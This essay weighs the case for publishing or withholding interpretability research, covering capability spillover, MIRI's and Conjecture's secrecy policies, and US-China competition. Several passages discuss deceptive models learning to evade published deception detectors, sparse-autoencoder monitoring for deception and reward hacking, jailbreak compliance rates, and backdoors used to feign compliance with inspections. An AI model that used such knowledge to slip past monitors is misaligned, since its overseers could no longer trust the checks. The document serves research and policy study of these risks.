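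Publishing also helps with hiring. Hobbhahn and Chan noted that academic careers depend on publications and that published work gives an organisation legitimacy. Carlini, for example, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic, partly because of DeepMind's publication rules.

Investors are now part of the audience too. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, and Zvi remarked in *AI #192* that its messages to investors differed from its other rhetoric. The company went public the next month. Shareholders may like a long safety report, but they will probably like it less if it argues for halting development.

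In 2023, commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan's LessWrong article disagreed about how far such interests shape the research. One guessed that Anthropic's interpretability team was under a lot of pressure to produce insights that would help the rest of the company improve its models. In this commenter's experience, claims that a team's goals are quite different from those of the rest of its organisation usually turn out to be wrong. Another commenter doubted that managers were setting the team's direction this way, and thought the team probably chose its own research while the company influenced it through hiring and culture.

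The first commenter also thought the team faced a subtler pressure, because people want to do work that excites their colleagues, and the most exciting work at Anthropic was closely connected to improving models. The commenter thought this probably wasn't the main pressure on the team but was likely to be substantial. Another commenter expected that the team would love to make neural networks much better understood without making them smarter, while the company supported the research partly for a possible competitive advantage. That person saw no harm in this as long as the researchers had some power of their own. None of the commenters offered evidence from inside the company.

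Their argument was about what the team chooses to study, and it doesn't explain publication very well. If the team found a way to make Claude much better, it would make commercial sense to keep it secret. Commercial motives better explain why a company would publish results that make it look careful or attract recruits. They would also lead it to withhold damaging results as well as valuable ones, so the published record might be more flattering than the truth.

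*AuditBench* is some evidence against a strong bias of this kind. After Amodei had presented interpretability as a future "MRI for AI", a group including Anthropic staff reported that it did worse than cheaper methods. The admission about Mythos 5 is also evidence against such a bias. But outsiders can't tell how many results Anthropic decided not to publish.

A reason for publishing can be self-serving and still be sound. A company's motive for running a test matters little if outsiders can rerun it, but it matters more when they have to trust the company, as they do for most claims about the inside of Claude.

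### Training against a published test

Publishing a detection method also carries a risk that Hobbhahn and Chan called "leaking the alignment test set". Developers normally test a model on examples kept out of its training, because a model can do well on examples it has practised without learning the general skill. Hobbhahn and Chan worried that developers would train their models against published tools for detecting deception, and that the models would then stop deceiving in ways the tools could detect but might still deceive in ways nobody had thought of. They recommended keeping some tests in reserve. They also thought future models might read about the methods people use to check them. They considered both problems much less important than the spillover into capability.

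Amodei made the same comparison in a footnote, writing that methods such as RLHF should serve as the training set for alignment and interpretability as the test set, an independent check that training hasn't contaminated. He concluded that developers should be very hesitant to train a commercial model directly on interpretability results, since this would destroy the test's independence. He added that they should avoid consulting the results too often during one training run to decide what to change, because this also leaks information about the test into the training, though much more slowly than training on the results directly.

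Suppose, for illustration, that one in five of the models a company might produce is secretly deceptive, and that a detector flags 90% of the deceptive models and 5% of the honest ones. A model that passes has about a 2.6% chance of being deceptive. Now suppose that training against the detector has taught deceptive models to avoid it, so that it flags only 20% of them, while just as many are deceptive as before. A model that passes now has about a 17% chance of being deceptive, barely below the 20% chance before testing, yet the company would see the same clean result in both cases.

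Existing deception detectors may be easy to fool. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that detectors trained only on neutral examples relied on superficial cues and failed after trivial changes. Training on four additional writing styles improved their performance on styles that weren't in the training data.

It is less clear how much of this risk comes from publishing. A company can train against its own secret detector as easily as against a published one. Publishing adds the risk that other developers will do the same, though they would first have to rebuild the detector for their own models. A developer might do this to pass an audit, or might use the detector in good faith to remove a fault, without noticing that the fault had only become harder to see. Either way, people who trusted the model because it had passed would be misled.

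One problem with the argument that publication lets outsiders check safety claims is that a regulator is most likely to require a well-known, tested method, which developers can also most easily train against. A company could publish the general method and keep the test cases and thresholds secret, but outsiders would then be less able to confirm results themselves.

Anthropic's practice comes close to the second danger in Amodei's footnote. *Section 4b*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated system that picked out sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). The system regularly sampled transcripts from the later stage of training, flagged those in which one of these features was unusually active, and grouped them to filter for worrying behaviour. Anthropic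 used much the same procedure for Claude Opus 4.7.

Monitoring a model in this way differs from training it on the features. But if Anthropic's staff change the training whenever the system flags something, the test becomes a little less independent each time. An outsider would need to know how often that happened to judge how independent the test still is.

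## MIRI's 2018 secrecy policy and later arguments for closed research

MIRI went much further than holding back a few test cases and made secrecy the default for most of its research. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, its executive director, Nate Soares (2018), announced that most results would from then on "remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". MIRI would usually decide to release a result only if it expected a specific safety benefit.

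The rule covered most results, but MIRI went on publishing some theoretical work. Soares also accepted that the findings would eventually have to reach the people who build AI to be useful.

### What MIRI was keeping private

MIRI called the aim of its research "deconfusion", which was different from interpretability as Anthropic or Google DeepMind practise it. Soares used the word to mean becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity, which confused him at ten as much as it had confused the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he was no longer confused, because he had learned the coherent concepts that later mathematicians worked out. He thought that people were still confused in the same way about what it means to aim a powerful AI system at a goal.

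MIRI's new projects included a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights step by step to reduce its errors. The alternative was supposed to be transparent from the start. MIRI wasn't trying to look inside existing models, because it expected that general AI built on principles like those in use in 2018 would be too opaque to align. Soares wrote that the new methods wouldn't be classifying cat pictures any time soon. Anyone who cites the policy as a precedent for interpretability therefore has to check whether each reason for secrecy still applies.

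### The reasons

Soares said he was only trying to convey how he thought about the decision, and didn't claim that any rational person in his position would do the same.

MIRI was in a hurry because it thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was a likely cause of catastrophe and didn't know how much time was left. Urgency could equally be a reason to publish, so that more people can help. But Soares thought the work was largely serial, because researchers had to clear up some confusions before they could clear up others, and that small groups had often made this kind of progress, so more readers wouldn't have helped much. In 2023, however, he described interpretability as some of the best research for a large number of people to approach incrementally. By his own account, then, this reason for secrecy is much weaker for interpretability.

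He also thought that half-formed ideas were of little use to anyone else. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes and diagrams on electromagnetism, and James Clerk Maxwell later expressed their content in a few equations. Soares compared MIRI's research at the time to Faraday's notebooks, and thought most scientists could reasonably wait for the equations. Even MIRI's finished theories had few users. Machine-learning researchers weren't using logical induction, for example, which is a way of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Interpretability papers differ here too, since outsiders have rebuilt and extended Anthropic's methods soon after reading about them.

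The reason that surprised some readers was that secrecy could make it easier for researchers to think. MIRI's staff knew that an idea about alignment might also help capability, and Soares reported that many of them flinched away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet thought through. At retreats where everyone knew that the discussions would stay private, people said they thought more freely. The only evidence is their own reports, but the mechanism is plausible. David Manheim, commenting on the announcement, recognised it from biosecurity, where people avoid discussing some defences in public because doing so might give an attacker ideas.

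The policy was meant to let researchers share an idea with colleagues and judge its danger only before sharing it more widely. A company can get much of this benefit without making secrecy the default. If Anthropic's researchers can talk freely among themselves and infohazard review happens only before publication, they don't have to censor their thinking either.

Soares added that thinking about how work will look to others takes a surprising amount of attention. He compared MIRI's choice to that of startups that operate in "stealth mode" so they can concentrate. He didn't consider this a major reason on its own.

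### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Soares's remaining reason was that nobody could tell in advance which insights would help capability. He gave two comparisons from mathematics.

Computers round numbers, so their answers are slightly wrong. Interval arithmetic tracks the error by calculating with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. For the square root of a number between 2 and 3, it might return 1.41 and 1.74, and the true answer is certain to lie between them. This method requires careful thought about errors but doesn't speed up the calculation, so its discoverer could publish it without helping anyone train a bigger model. Soares wrote that if MIRI's insights turned out to be like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible so that AI developers would adopt them.

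Probability theory is harder to judge. It was central to how people discovered machine learning, and researchers still use it to think about their algorithms. But knowing it isn't enough to build a system that recognises cats in photographs, and a programmer can build one without thinking much about probability. If a theory of alignment turned out to be similar, it might benefit capabilities only years later, in work its discoverers had not foreseen. Soares concluded that MIRI should be conservative about releases and be prepared to delay them, possibly for a very long time.

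In interpretability, a probe that checks a finished model for signs of deception is fairly close to interval arithmetic, because it adds a check without making the model better at anything. The account of induction heads is closer to probability theory, because it helped inspire the H3 architecture without being a design for a new model itself. The comparison has limits, since developers can use a tool for inspecting models to fix ordinary product faults as well as dangerous ones.

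### Which reasons depend on the reader

Only part of this argument concerns who might read the research. Writing takes time and half-formed ideas are confusing, whoever the readers are, so haste, focus and the small value of rough notes would have favoured the policy even if nobody outside MIRI had been trying to build more powerful AI. The worry about advancing AI capabilities does depend on the readers, and so, at least in part, does the worry about researchers flinching. An interpretability team that cites MIRI as a reason for secrecy should therefore say whether it is worried about its readers or just wants to get on with its work.

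Soares also wrote that the capability worry matters less if AGI is only a few years away. If deep learning was already close to AGI, MIRI's abstract ideas would have little time to influence it, and they would be valuable mainly if they could be used directly on deep-learning systems. MIRI's staff disagreed about how soon AGI would arrive, and he wasn't willing to commit to a policy that was safe only if it was close.

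This point applies less well to interpretability, which studies the kind of model that companies are already building. A useful finding could affect a training run within months. Short timelines make slow, indirect effects less worrying, because an insight that takes ten years to help capability won't matter much if dangerous systems arrive in three. But they don't reduce the worry about a result that developers can use immediately.

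### The costs MIRI expected

Soares listed five ways in which the policy would make MIRI's work harder:

- Attracting and judging new researchers would be harder, because MIRI would have fewer chances to try out collaborations.
- Researchers elsewhere would lose insights that could have sped up their work.
- MIRI would get less feedback from visitors and outside scientists.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved their money.
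- Keeping research private would bring social costs and administrative work.

MIRI planned to work hard on the recruiting problem and wasn't very worried about slowing other researchers down. It expected to bear the other drawbacks in full. Soares explained that these drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting such a policy years earlier. He said it now seemed workable because money was less scarce and outreach no longer seemed to be what MIRI did best. He also acknowledged that the later a result comes out, the less time others have to build on it and the more likely they are to waste effort rediscovering it. On balance, he expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research significantly.

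Bensinger (2018) linked to the announcement on LessWrong in *On MIRI's new research directions*, and commenters there described some of these costs. TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on related problems, expected it would be frustrating to duplicate insights MIRI already had, though he thought the policy might be beneficial. Donald Hobson was concerned about newcomers, because he thought many of the people who would make the breakthroughs weren't yet researchers and were learning the subject by reading MIRI's work. He suggested that MIRI put even rough notes online once it was confident they were safe.

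John Maxwell argued for having several independent safety teams, because they would be unlikely to overlook the same fatal flaw. He cited a description of NASA giving three teams the same specification and having the system follow the majority when their programs disagreed, since the programs were unlikely to share a bug. Secrecy doesn't rule out having several teams, and might even keep them more independent, but somebody eventually has to compare their work.

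Maxwell also thought MIRI was confusing itself by using "optimization" both for finding the highest or lowest value of a function and for an agent changing the world to suit its preferences. He could make this criticism only because MIRI had published the passage, and outsiders could not give MIRI similar feedback on the technical work it kept private.

Ben Pace called the policy "a very bad strategy" for outreach and building a field, but thought it made sense for an organisation focused entirely on its own research.

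### How the research turned out

In a May 2019 review of its previous year's work, MIRI described progress on the new projects as steady and significant but much slower than it would have liked, partly because of the usual difficulties of developing software.

The review also scored predictions that Scott Garrabrant, who led MIRI's theoretical work on agents, had made a year earlier about how much progress MIRI would publish in each area. He had predicted modest progress (a score of 3) both on decision theory and on how an agent can model a world that contains it. The published work earned a 2 on the first and a 1 on the second. More research had stayed private than he expected, so the scores did not measure MIRI's overall progress. MIRI decided not to make predictions for 2019 because it was too hard to know what it would disclose, and outsiders lost one of the few ways they had to check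 its forecasts.

MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quoted Soares as saying that the private project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky still had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He didn't know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. He also thought the work had been moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) put it more mildly, reporting less concrete progress than expected and a plan to scale the work back.

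Soares didn't include secrecy among the possible causes. Secrecy could have contributed to poor execution if an outside critic would have spotted a mistake early, but outsiders can't check this without seeing the work. A project this ambitious could easily have failed in public too. In the same update, MIRI said it was still quite pessimistic about most other alignment proposals it had seen, many of them published.

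The outcome is better evidence on the narrower question of whether secrecy speeds up research. Soares had predicted that it would, but two years later he thought the research had been too slow. The work might have gone even more slowly in the open, so this doesn't refute him, but MIRI's experience gives other groups little reason to expect a speed-up.

Other groups also learned less from the failure than they could have. When Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than simpler methods, other groups could see what the team had tried and adjust their own plans. MIRI's update explained the project's purpose but gave no technical account of what had gone wrong, so another group could spend years on a similar idea without knowing where MIRI got stuck.

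In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee wrote that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had "resulted in (essentially) nothing" but still seemed to have been the right bet. Given those dates, it may not have been exactly the same project. The employee called MIRI's Agent Foundations work a "slam dunk" because many of its ideas had become basic to how people discuss agency in AI. That team published much of its work, which presumably helped the ideas spread. But the two efforts differed in many other ways, so this doesn't show that publishing made the difference.

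Funding seems to have been less of a problem than MIRI feared. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, gave it $4.38 million in 2020, and support from that year and the next let it go six years without a fundraiser. When it appealed to a wider public in late 2025, a reader asked for a list of its outputs and budgets, and assumed that MIRI had withheld most of its work as too dangerous to share. A MIRI employee replied that it didn't publish exhaustive lists because it wanted room to try unusual projects without justifying each one, not because the work was dangerous. The reader couldn't have told from outside which reason applied, and a company that withholds research for commercial reasons benefits from the same confusion.

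By 2024 MIRI had put policy and communication ahead of research, because it had lost hope that technical work would succeed in time and had found politicians and the public more receptive than it expected. These reasons have little to do with secrecy, but the 2018 policy had been workable partly because MIRI could neglect outreach, and after the change it no longer could.

### Soares on interpretability

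In 2023 Soares applied part of this argument to interpretability. By then, some safety researchers were nervous about H3. Chan recalled in a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* that concern on Twitter about H3 had prompted the discussion that led to his article with Hobbhahn.

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares still supported interpretability research, but he didn't think all of it should stay open indefinitely. He thought researchers whose understanding of AI could significantly advance the most capable systems should keep that understanding private. He proposed a cross-organisation network whose members would share freely with one another and promise not to use what they learned to advance capabilities.

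He didn't think the field had reached that point, because he guessed that it wasn't close to such insights, and he thought it still needed to grow. He also thought it much more important to stop people publishing direct capability research. But if interpretability became good enough to make a real difference to safety, he expected researchers to find serious capability improvements first, and they would need to have closed their work by then.

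This proposal is more limited than the 2018 policy and relies on fewer reasons. Soares didn't argue that interpretability researchers would think better in private or that their ideas were too rough to share, and he accepted that secrecy would slow them down. He also accepted the relative-progress argument in principle, agreeing that open publication could bring dangerous AI closer and still improve humanity's chances, but he suspected that it didn't in practice. He gave no estimate and left researchers to weigh the trade-off.

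The hardest part would be knowing when to close the field. A field that grows in the open trains hundreds of people who expect to publish, and they would have to stop just as their results became most interesting. If Bushnaq is right that nobody can sort insights in advance, they might realise it was time to close only after publishing the result that showed it. Soares's proposal would then have to begin earlier, when closing the field does more damage to its growth.

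### Conjecture's rules for keeping secrets

Conjecture, an AI safety startup, had already tried to turn such concerns into company policy. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) applied only to information that could directly speed up progress in AI capabilities, and explicitly excluded public-relations and reputational risks. Google DeepMind's reported rules, by contrast, also covered findings that made Gemini look bad.

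Conjecture listed code, techniques and theories that help people train networks faster as examples of dangerous information. It also wanted to hide its use of, or even interest in, training techniques that others had already published, since revealing this might draw attention to them. By that standard, an interpretability team could do harm just by revealing which known method it found useful.

At Conjecture, every project was secret, private or public. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project, while a private one was open to named groups, possibly including other organisations. A coordinator, initially the company's head, Connor Leahy, had access to everything. Anyone could ask to start a project as secret, and Leahy needed a good reason to refuse. A private project could become public only if all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agreed. Anyone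 who intentionally leaked, including senior managers, would lose their job.

Conjecture justified the lists with arithmetic. If each of 30 employees has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. At 95% each it is 21%, and at 90% it is 4%. The calculation assumes that each person's behaviour is independent of the others', but it shows why Soares's network would be hard to run at the size he wanted the field to reach. With 300 members at 99% each, the chance that nobody leaks is about 5%.

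The rule for releasing information has the opposite weakness, because it requires everyone to agree. If each member of a project has a 90% chance of agreeing to publish, a team of three will all agree 73% of the time, and a team of ten only 35% of the time. So a large project is more likely to leak by accident and less likely to publish. One uneasy colleague could keep a harmless result secret for years.

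Conjecture acknowledged other drawbacks of secrecy. Sharing information keeps people from duplicating work and lets managers check that projects are useful. The company also wrote that 99% of ideas are "brain food" rather than solutions, and that their whole value comes from being shared. It expected secrecy to be emotionally hard on staff who couldn't discuss their work with colleagues. It designed the policy mainly to prevent accidental leaks and left protection against spies to other rules.

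### How much caution is worth its cost

Commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan's *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* disagreed about whether interpretability needs special caution at all. One thought it was probably reasonable to withhold a result that its discoverers strongly suspected would advance capabilities, but said this applied to any research. The commenter didn't think interpretability was likely enough to help capabilities to justify general caution. On this view, someone with a specific reason to think their work on nuclear fission could lead to a bomb perhaps shouldn't publish it, but a vague worry isn't enough.

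James Payor, who joined MIRI's research staff in 2018, the year it adopted its policy, argued by contrast for invitation-only workshops. He said that improving capability seems easier in practice than understanding the improvements, and that capability attracts far more people, attention and money. On this view, researchers will often have only a vague worry before they publish, because someone else will find the harmful use afterward.

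Both replies leave out a problem that is particularly serious for interpretability. A safety group can keep a method of detecting deception secret, but the method protects nobody until the companies that train the most powerful models use it. Those companies are also the best placed to use it to make their models more capable. MIRI could postpone this problem because it was still looking for basic concepts and had nothing ready to use, whereas an interpretability tool may be ready as soon as it works.

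Whether it is better to publish or withhold by default depends mostly on how bad the worst missed result would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field produces 100 results, of which 98 would each do one unit of good if published and two would do serious harm. If researchers publish by default and reviewers catch one of the harmful results, the field gains 98 units minus the harm from the other. If they withhold by default and release only the 20 results that are most clearly safe, it gains 20. Withholding is better only if the missed result does more than 78 times as much harm as an ordinary paper does good.

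As far as anyone can tell, H3 was nowhere near that harmful. But Hobbhahn and Chan expected a few results to have most of the impact, and Soares was worried about results that nobody had found yet. Someone who thinks one of those results could bring dangerous AI years closer would not consider 80 to 1 an extreme ratio.

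## What changes when a rival state's program is among the readers

MIRI wanted secrecy because dangerous AI might arrive too soon, an argument that hardly depended on who built it. But governments care a great deal about who builds it, as do the companies that publish much of the interpretability research. Once a rival state's program is reading, a publisher has to ask whether a result helps that program catch up, as well as whether it makes dangerous AI arrive sooner.

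### Spending a lead

In his April 2025 essay, Amodei called for interpretability research across the whole scientific community and for export controls on advanced chips to secure a lead for democracies. He argued that if the United States and its allies were clearly ahead, they could use part of that lead to get interpretability right before building the most powerful systems, and still build them first. He thought well-enforced controls could put them one or two years ahead. If the United States and China built such systems at the same time, he expected geopolitical pressure to make any slowdown essentially impossible.

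A little earlier, he had told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, that with a two-year lead the United States might spend six months making sure its own systems were safe. He didn't think a longer lead was feasible. He preferred chip controls to simply going faster, because a country that stays ahead by speeding up loses the time it needs to be careful.

Six months looks short by Amodei's own forecasts. If his "MRI for AI" took five years, the short end of his range, and immensely capable systems came in 2027, it would be about three years late. The largest lead he thought possible would cover two of those years, and faster research would have to make up the rest. On these numbers, he needed many researchers working on the problem as much as he needed the lead. Anthropic had a more ambitious goal, interpretability that could reliably detect most model problems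 by 2027.

The two wishes seem to conflict, because a rival can read an open paper as easily as an ally can. Amodei apparently wasn't worried, since he told ChinaTalk he would be happy for DeepSeek, then the leading Chinese developer, to copy Anthropic's interpretability and other safety methods. Both wishes can come true if the lead depends on chips rather than ideas, because a rival can't get chips by reading interpretability papers.

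### How much of the lead is made of ideas

Amodei had set out that premise in January 2025 in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, when DeepSeek's new models came close to American ones at lower cost. He called an idea that gets the same result from less computing a "compute multiplier". A 2x multiplier halves the cost of reaching a given capability. He wrote that every leading company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes one of about 2x, and very occasionally one of about 10x. He guessed that together they were cutting the cost roughly fourfold each year. Companies spend the savings on smarter models, so a developer with more chips stays ahead of one with the same ideas and fewer chips.

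Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, calls algorithmic progress a multiplier of computing power and "not a substitute for it", because finding better algorithms takes experiments, and experiments take chips. It cites one estimate that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and another that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. A published idea that doubled everyone's efficiency would not change the United States' elevenfold advantage.

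But people count a lead in months, and the same idea can save one side more months than the other. At Amodei's rate of fourfold a year, a developer whose chip supply isn't growing needs six months of ordinary progress to match a 2x idea, under two months to match a 1.2x idea, and about twenty to match a 10x one. If a developer's spending also grows tenfold a year, roughly the figure Amodei gave for the industry in March 2025, its effective computing power grows about fortyfold a year, so the 2x idea saves it only a little over two months. The better chip controls work, the more months a published efficiency gain saves the country they target. These estimates are rough, since the fourfold rate is a guess and money isn't the same as chips. The effect doesn't cancel the advantage the controls give, but it does mean that a lead in chips isn't a reason to give away every idea.

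Amodei doesn't give away every idea. In March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations event *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said the industry had "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" and that he was sure people were trying to steal them. He also called understanding what goes on inside models a public good, and said Anthropic had published all of its work on it. Olah had described weighing each release, so either the company's reviews had never stopped an interpretability paper or Amodei was speaking loosely.

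DeepSeek does not clearly support either side's view of the premise. Amodei judged that its V3 model came close to American models seven to ten months older, and he credited the company with real engineering innovations, including a better way of managing the stored results that a model reuses as it writes. But he estimated that it had perhaps a half or a third as many chips as the major American developers, so it had plenty of hardware as well as good ideas.

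According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, China had continuously narrowed the gap by September 2026 despite the restrictions. Anthropic blames smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asian data centres, and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter controls, so it isn't a neutral judge of how they keep up. If it is right, though, they were already using knowledge to make up for missing chips, and most of that knowledge came out through AI products. Combining openness with a lead, as Amodei proposes, looks workable as long as interpretability papers rarely contain a large compute multiplier. H3, the best-documented case of spillover, seems to have owed little of its efficiency to the research on induction heads.

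### The date model with a rival in it

In the earlier model, everyone reached dangerous capability on the same date. To include a rival, suppose one country, the leader, could build a dangerous system first but can hold back until its interpretability is adequate, at date S. The rival doesn't wait, and builds its own system at date R. The leader's margin is R − S, the time it has left before the rival's system is built once its own safety work is done.

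Publishing brings S forward by *a* months and R forward by *r* months, so the margin changes by *a* − *r*, and publishing helps only if *a* is greater than *r*. The numbers in this table are again invented and are in months from today. In this example, the leader could build the system at month 36.

| Case | a | r | S | R | Lead | Months spent waiting | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing published | 0 | 0 | 48 | 52 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
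| Outsiders help a lot | 10 | 5 | 38 | 47 | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| Outsiders help a little | 3 | 5 | 45 | 47 | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| Little help, large spillover | 3 | 8 | 45 | 44 | 8 | 9 | −1 |

When outsiders help a lot, the margin more than doubles even though the lead shrinks from 16 months to 11. With little help and a large spillover, the leader must choose, as Amodei feared, between deploying a system it can't inspect and letting the rival go first.

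Publishing doesn't change when the leader could build the system, because the leader already knows what it publishes. A rival can save months by reading the paper, but the leader saves months only if people elsewhere do something useful with it and the results come back. The relative-progress argument still holds, but only under a stricter condition. The publisher has to expect enough outside safety work to make up for what the rival learns, not counting months that outsiders save for somebody else's safety research.

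Amodei has since asked for something like the waiting described in the table. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for developers to slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. NDTV reports that he also wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". As Kumari notes in *AI slow down* (2026), he accepted that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows.

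The model leaves out several things that would make waiting harder. It treats the leader as one decision-maker, when several American companies would all have to hold back. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a law could bind all of them, but that nothing comparable could bind the United States and China. President Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown in September 2026 because China could overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). No one knows R, either. In May 2026 Anthropic said American systems were at least several months ahead, but called such estimates uncertain. A leader that waits 12 months because it believes it is 16 months ahead will fall behind if its lead is really eight months.

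The rival may also react. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China won't agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. If Beijing expects the United States to use its margin to stay ahead for good, it has a reason to bring R forward by every means it has, and interpretability papers may be the least important of those means. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) answered Amodei's January essay by arguing that China's advances made collaboration the rational response.

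### Outside researchers and outside checks

The argument that publishing brings help from outside researchers weakens less than one might expect when a rival state is reading, because some of those researchers are in the rival country. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, report that China became the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers in 2017 and remained so. They also note that a team at Microsoft's research institution in China introduced deep residual networks in 2015, which greatly advanced the field. A publisher of interpretability research that shut out Chinese readers would lose contributions like the Fudan team's improvement to circuit tracing, but it would keep most of its help, since American researchers wrote the large majority of their safety papers without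 a foreign co-author.

Publishing research so that outsiders can check a company's claims matters more between states, because a rival government has more reason than a customer to doubt the company's word. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, but also wrote that pacing AI globally would require China's cooperation. According to KPBS, China's foreign ministry spokesman complained of fearmongering in response, and the state-run Global Times described the essay as in effect a Cold War playbook.

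Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that only really compelling evidence of a threat to every country might persuade the United States and China to hold back, and he advised people who wanted a pause to look for that evidence first. Even if interpretability supplies it, officials in Beijing would need to believe it despite distrusting the people presenting it. They are more likely to believe it if their own scientists can repeat the experiment on a Chinese model, which they couldn't do if the findings were shared only in a private briefing in Washington.

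Any agreement to limit AI would also need inspections. In the Cold War's Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify nuclear limits. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals would trust an AI agreement more if they developed the checking technology together, from the lowest layer up. They warn that one side could hide a backdoor that lets it feign compliance, so they suggest developing the technology in the open and paying people who find flaws.

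Training against a published test also becomes a bigger problem. A state that wanted to pass an inspection could deliberately train its own model against the test for as long as it liked, so inspectors would need tests the state hadn't practised on.

### Making a rival's AI safer

Besides setting a deadline for the leader, the rival's arrival puts a second powerful system in the world, and its builders may or may not be able to tell what it is doing. A model that escaped its developers' control in one country could do harm in every country. Under secrecy, the rival reaches month 52 with only the tools it has made for itself, whereas publishing gives it the leader's tools all along, even in the case where publishing cuts the leader's margin from four months to two.

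The companies accept in principle that this matters. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that the world has an interest in safe AI wherever people build it, but added that talks with China would go best while the United States held a large lead. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. The members would also coordinate on AI's risks, but he didn't say whether they should share safety research with countries outside the coalition. Anthropic went on publishing openly, and released the code for its Jacobian lens in July.

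The strength of the argument depends largely on whether the rival would use the tools. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's uninspected system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that affects everyone, and that good interpretability tools would cut this to 4%. If there is an even chance that the rival uses them, publishing lowers the expected risk to 7%, and someone might gladly give up two months of their lead for that. If the chance is one in ten, the risk falls only to 9.4%.

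The record on other safety measures isn't encouraging. Amodei told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek's model was among the worst Anthropic had tested for giving out information about biological weapons, and that it had no blocks at all. Anthropic's May 2026 paper cites a US government test in which a later DeepSeek model, under a common jailbreaking technique, complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Anthropic also wrote that, as of the previous year, only three of the 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. Methods for training a model to refuse had been public for years, so DeepSeek didn't lack a published method.

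Still, refusing dangerous requests mostly protects other people, so a developer can neglect it with little harm to itself. A tool that detects when a model is deceiving its makers protects the makers. A government that wants obedient AI therefore has a selfish reason to use it, and an authoritarian government perhaps has a stronger one. The even chance in the example may be too low for this kind of research, though no one has measured the real chance.

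### Rivals who shared safety technology

In the best-known precedent, the United States shared basic designs for Permissive Action Links with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. These devices prevent anyone without authority from detonating a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues, drawing on a 2024 article by Jeffrey Ding, give two conditions that made this possible. Both countries saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and early versions of the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

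Interpretability research meets the first condition but only sometimes the second. A lock on a warhead doesn't make the explosion any bigger, but an account of how a model works may show someone how to build a better model. That risk is greater for a detailed map of the mechanisms in a leading company's newest model than for a small classifier that checks a model's activity for signs of deception, which is fairly close to a lock. The Americans also gave their designs to one government for a specific purpose, so the precedent supports giving a rival a chosen safety device at least as well as it supports publishing for everyone.

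Bucknall and colleagues looked for areas of AI safety in which rivals could cooperate now. They considered four risks:

- The work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere.
- It might help the rival more than the country that shares it.
- It might expose sensitive information, for example about weapons or infrastructure.
- It might give one side a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor.

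They judged that methods for verifying claims about AI systems, and agreed protocols such as incident-reporting standards, carried less risk than shared infrastructure or evaluations. They didn't assess interpretability, but parts of their reasoning apply to it. Verification is comparatively safe because it mostly confirms what one side has already claimed, so neither side learns much. They noted that a method that reveals unknown properties of a system loses that advantage, and most interpretability research is meant to reveal such properties.

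They also warned about sharing techniques that draw out a model's best performance. Telling a model to "think step by step" is valuable for evaluations, but it also made models much better at many tasks, and some developers now build it into a model's standing instructions. An interpretability tool that brings out abilities a model wasn't showing could likewise be used both to evaluate models and to make them more capable. Publishing carries less of the fourth risk than joint work does, because a reader of a paper gets no access to the publisher's systems.

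On this reasoning, an interpretability test for one agreed claim would be easier to share than a general method for exploring models. The Open Skies Treaty worked similarly. Its members let other countries fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors whose resolution was fixed in advance, so that each country learned enough to feel safer without seeing everything.

### The replies

The simplest objection to helping a rival is that the rival may use only the research that improves its models' capabilities and ignore the rest. Bucknall and colleagues list this among the risks of cooperation, since a rival could gain more in capability than the country that shared the work. A company can't prevent this once it publishes a paper. But the strength of the objection depends on the size of the capability gains, and the known gains from interpretability are modest.

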